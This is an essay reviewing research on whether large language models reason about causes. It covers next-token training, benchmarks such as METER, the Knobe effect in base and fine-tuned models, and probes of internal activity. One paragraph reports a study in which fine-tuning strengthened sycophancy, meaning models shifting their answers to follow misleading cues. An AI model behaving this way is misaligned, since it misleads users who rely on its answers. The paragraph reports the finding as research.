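Chi, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* that the way models are trained hinders causal reasoning. A model predicts each word from the words before it, but the order of words may not match the order of causes and effects. For example, a sentence can mention a closed school before the rain that closed it. The paper concludes that models can retrieve causal knowledge but can't derive new knowledge as people do.

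Training rewards a language model for predicting the next word but doesn't specify how, so it doesn't follow that the model only imitates human text. Suppose that in a story an alarm sounds only when two doors are open, and then one door closes. A model that tracks this dependence will predict the rest of the story better than one that relies only on which words tend to follow "alarm".

A second argument is that observational data alone may not reveal causes. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, point out that students who spend the least time on problem sets tend to get the highest grades. More records of the same kind would never show whether studying less helps or whether able students finish sooner. Finding out takes expert knowledge or an intervention, such as assigning study time at random.

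This would be a serious obstacle for a system that learned only from records of hours and grades. But a language model's training text also includes the results of experiments, which Zečević and colleagues themselves describe as a loophole. People also rely on reported results. Few have measured the temperature at the top of a mountain, for example.

Researchers have also trained small models on data they fully control. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) describes 45 tiny models trained only to predict the next item in a sequence. Their predictions were consistent with the causal structure behind the sequences, even in contexts excluded from training. In *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024), Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues trained a model on real games of Othello and chess, then gave it sequences of random legal moves. The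 model was more likely to continue with a legal move when its internal connections encoded a clear causal structure.

Arpit (2026) found in *CausalNTP* that models trained in the ordinary way kept using irrelevant words in their predictions, and neither more data nor a larger model fixed this. Predicting text can evidently teach a model some causal structure without teaching it to ignore what is irrelevant. This fits the results on colliders, where irrelevant sentences disrupted many models that otherwise reasoned well.

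### Causes that models could not have memorized

If models only recall causal facts, they should do badly on new ones. Chi and colleagues wrote questions from news published after January 1, 2024, which was later than the training data of the four models they tested. All four did worse than on older collections of questions, and Claude 3 Opus scored below 70% on the hard version. But the hard version also deliberately included misleading false causes. Without old and new questions of equal difficulty, it is unclear how much of the drop came from unfamiliar content.

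In *METER*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) controlled for memory more directly. They started from passages with marked causes and effects, and showed three advanced models each pair of events without its passage. They kept a pair only if all three models agreed that the events had no inherent causal link. Each of the 4,145 remaining passages has three five-option questions: one about a cause or effect in the passage, one about what a new action would lead to, and one about what would have happened if something had been different.

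| | Cause or effect | New action | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

Memorized facts can't explain the scores in the first column, since GPT-5 was one of the models that had found no link between the events. Reading comprehension could explain much of them, because many passages state the cause outright with words like "because". The counterfactual questions require more reasoning, and the models scored almost 20 points below people on them. Half of the counterfactual errors by Gemini 3 Flash, a related model, were answers the passage didn't support. This is roughly what one would expect if models fall back on general knowledge when a passage doesn't state the answer. However, some of the errors may reflect disputable reference answers, since Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the questions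 and answers before people edited them.

### Judging intentions before and after fine-tuning

If human-like judgments come directly from human text, a base model should already make them. Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this with the Knobe effect, people's tendency to judge a bad side effect as more intentional than a good one. The effect is relevant to explanation because people prefer explanations that cite deliberate acts.

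In one scenario, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing it will kill babies and not caring. The model rates how intentionally Bill caused the deaths, from 0 to 10. Half of the 80 scenarios have a bad side effect like this one, and in the other half someone knowingly causes a benefit without caring about it. The base and fine-tuned versions of each model rated every scenario 283 times. The table gives the average rating for bad side effects minus the average for good ones.

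| Model | Base | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.05 | 1.70 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −0.09 | 3.08 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.39 | 6.07 |

The effect was weak or absent in the base models but appeared in all six after fine-tuning, which suggests that the text used to train base models is not its only source. The fine-tuned models may have imitated the human answers and preferences used in fine-tuning rather than reasoned their way to the effect. In an earlier study, 22 people who rated 20 of the scenarios showed a difference of 3.15. The largest Gemma model showed nearly twice that difference and rated harmful side effects 9.83 on average, perhaps because its developers had trained it to treat harm as serious.

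The base models may also have failed to understand the task. They don't reliably follow instructions, and the prompt gave them no examples. A system that picked whole numbers from 0 to 10 at random would show no Knobe effect, and its average over 40 scenarios would have a standard deviation of 0.5 between runs. For the three mid-sized base models, that standard deviation was about 0.6. A fairer test would compare how likely a base model is to continue a story with "on purpose" after a harm and after a benefit.

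Raimondi and colleagues believe that the asymmetry was latent in the base models and that fine-tuning amplified it. Research on other biases offers some support. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that base models almost never changed their answers to follow a misleading cue, such as a suggested answer. Their internal activity still showed a faint trace of the bias, which fine-tuning made three to five times stronger.

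Raimondi and colleagues also replaced a fine-tuned model's internal activity at a single layer with the base model's. A layer is one of the successive stages of a model's calculation. At the layer where the replacement worked best, it removed the effect almost completely in all three mid-sized models. They conclude that a few middle-to-late layers encode the effect. But the replacement also discards everything the fine-tuned model calculated before that layer, so the experiment doesn't show that the effect is located there.

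### Answers inside the network

A wrong answer doesn't prove that a model missed the causal structure. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave eight fine-tuned models 80 questions about stories that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. The models' yes-or-no answers agreed with the story 35% to 53% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

Ding and Zhang then tried to read the answer from each model's internal activity with a probe, a simple formula that converts the activity to a yes or no. They fitted the probe to stories that agree with common sense and applied it unchanged to the other stories. For every model, the probe's answer matched the one supported by the story at least 97% of the time. The models seem to have encoded the story's content but then often answered from general knowledge anyway.

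*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) classes decoding with a probe as evidence of association, so it can show that information is present but not that the model uses it. When Ding and Zhang shifted the model's activity in the direction the probe had identified, the answers barely changed. They also acknowledge that the probe may have partly detected the form of the question.

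Their control experiment is better evidence for reasoning and doesn't need a probe. They wrote six kinds of short problem, in which one thing caused another, both had a common cause, or the two merely occurred together. Two of the kinds had identical statistics and differed only in what happened when someone intervened. With 24 problems of each kind, Qwen2.5-14B answered "yes" every time there was a direct cause and "no" every time there wasn't, as we would expect under the reasoning hypothesis. However, the problems came from fixed templates, and accuracy on one kind fell to 37.5% when the wording was more varied.

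### What would earn credit for explaining

By late 2026, AI models had proved long-standing mathematical conjectures, so it is no longer plausible that they can only repeat what people have written. But a model that can reason doesn't necessarily do so when it answers an everyday question, such as why the milk went off. It remains unclear how the model chooses the contrast and the cause in its answer.

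*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes three claims about models that explain people's decisions, each of which needs more evidence than the one before.

| Claim about the model | Evidence it needs | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| It predicts decisions | Accurate predictions of new choices | Why people made those choices |
| It produces a rationale | Judgments that its account is plausible and clear | Whether the account describes the real source of the choice |
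| It explains the decision | Tests that a merely plausible account would fail | Whether the result holds for other tasks and people |

Suppose a model correctly predicts that someone will turn down a gamble and attributes the choice to a fear of losses. A system could do equally well by predicting the choice and then attaching a familiar phrase from psychology. To rule this out, Wang suggests changing the point from which people count gains and losses, or using gambles that separate a fear of losses from a general dislike of risk. The explanation is supported if it correctly predicts how the choices change.

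One objection is that people would often fail this test too, since they also invent reasons after making a decision. Wang answers that psychologists don't accept people's own accounts as proof of what caused their decisions either. That is a good reply if the aim is to find what caused a decision, but not if it is to learn whether models explain as people do.

The same approach would work for explanations of events. Researchers could ask a model Lipton's question of why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, first with a story in which only Smith had syphilis. They could then add a sentence saying that Jones had it too, which makes syphilis the wrong answer to the same question. A model that only repeats the well-known link between the two diseases would still cite syphilis, while one that works out what made the difference would look for another cause or say that the story doesn't give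 one.
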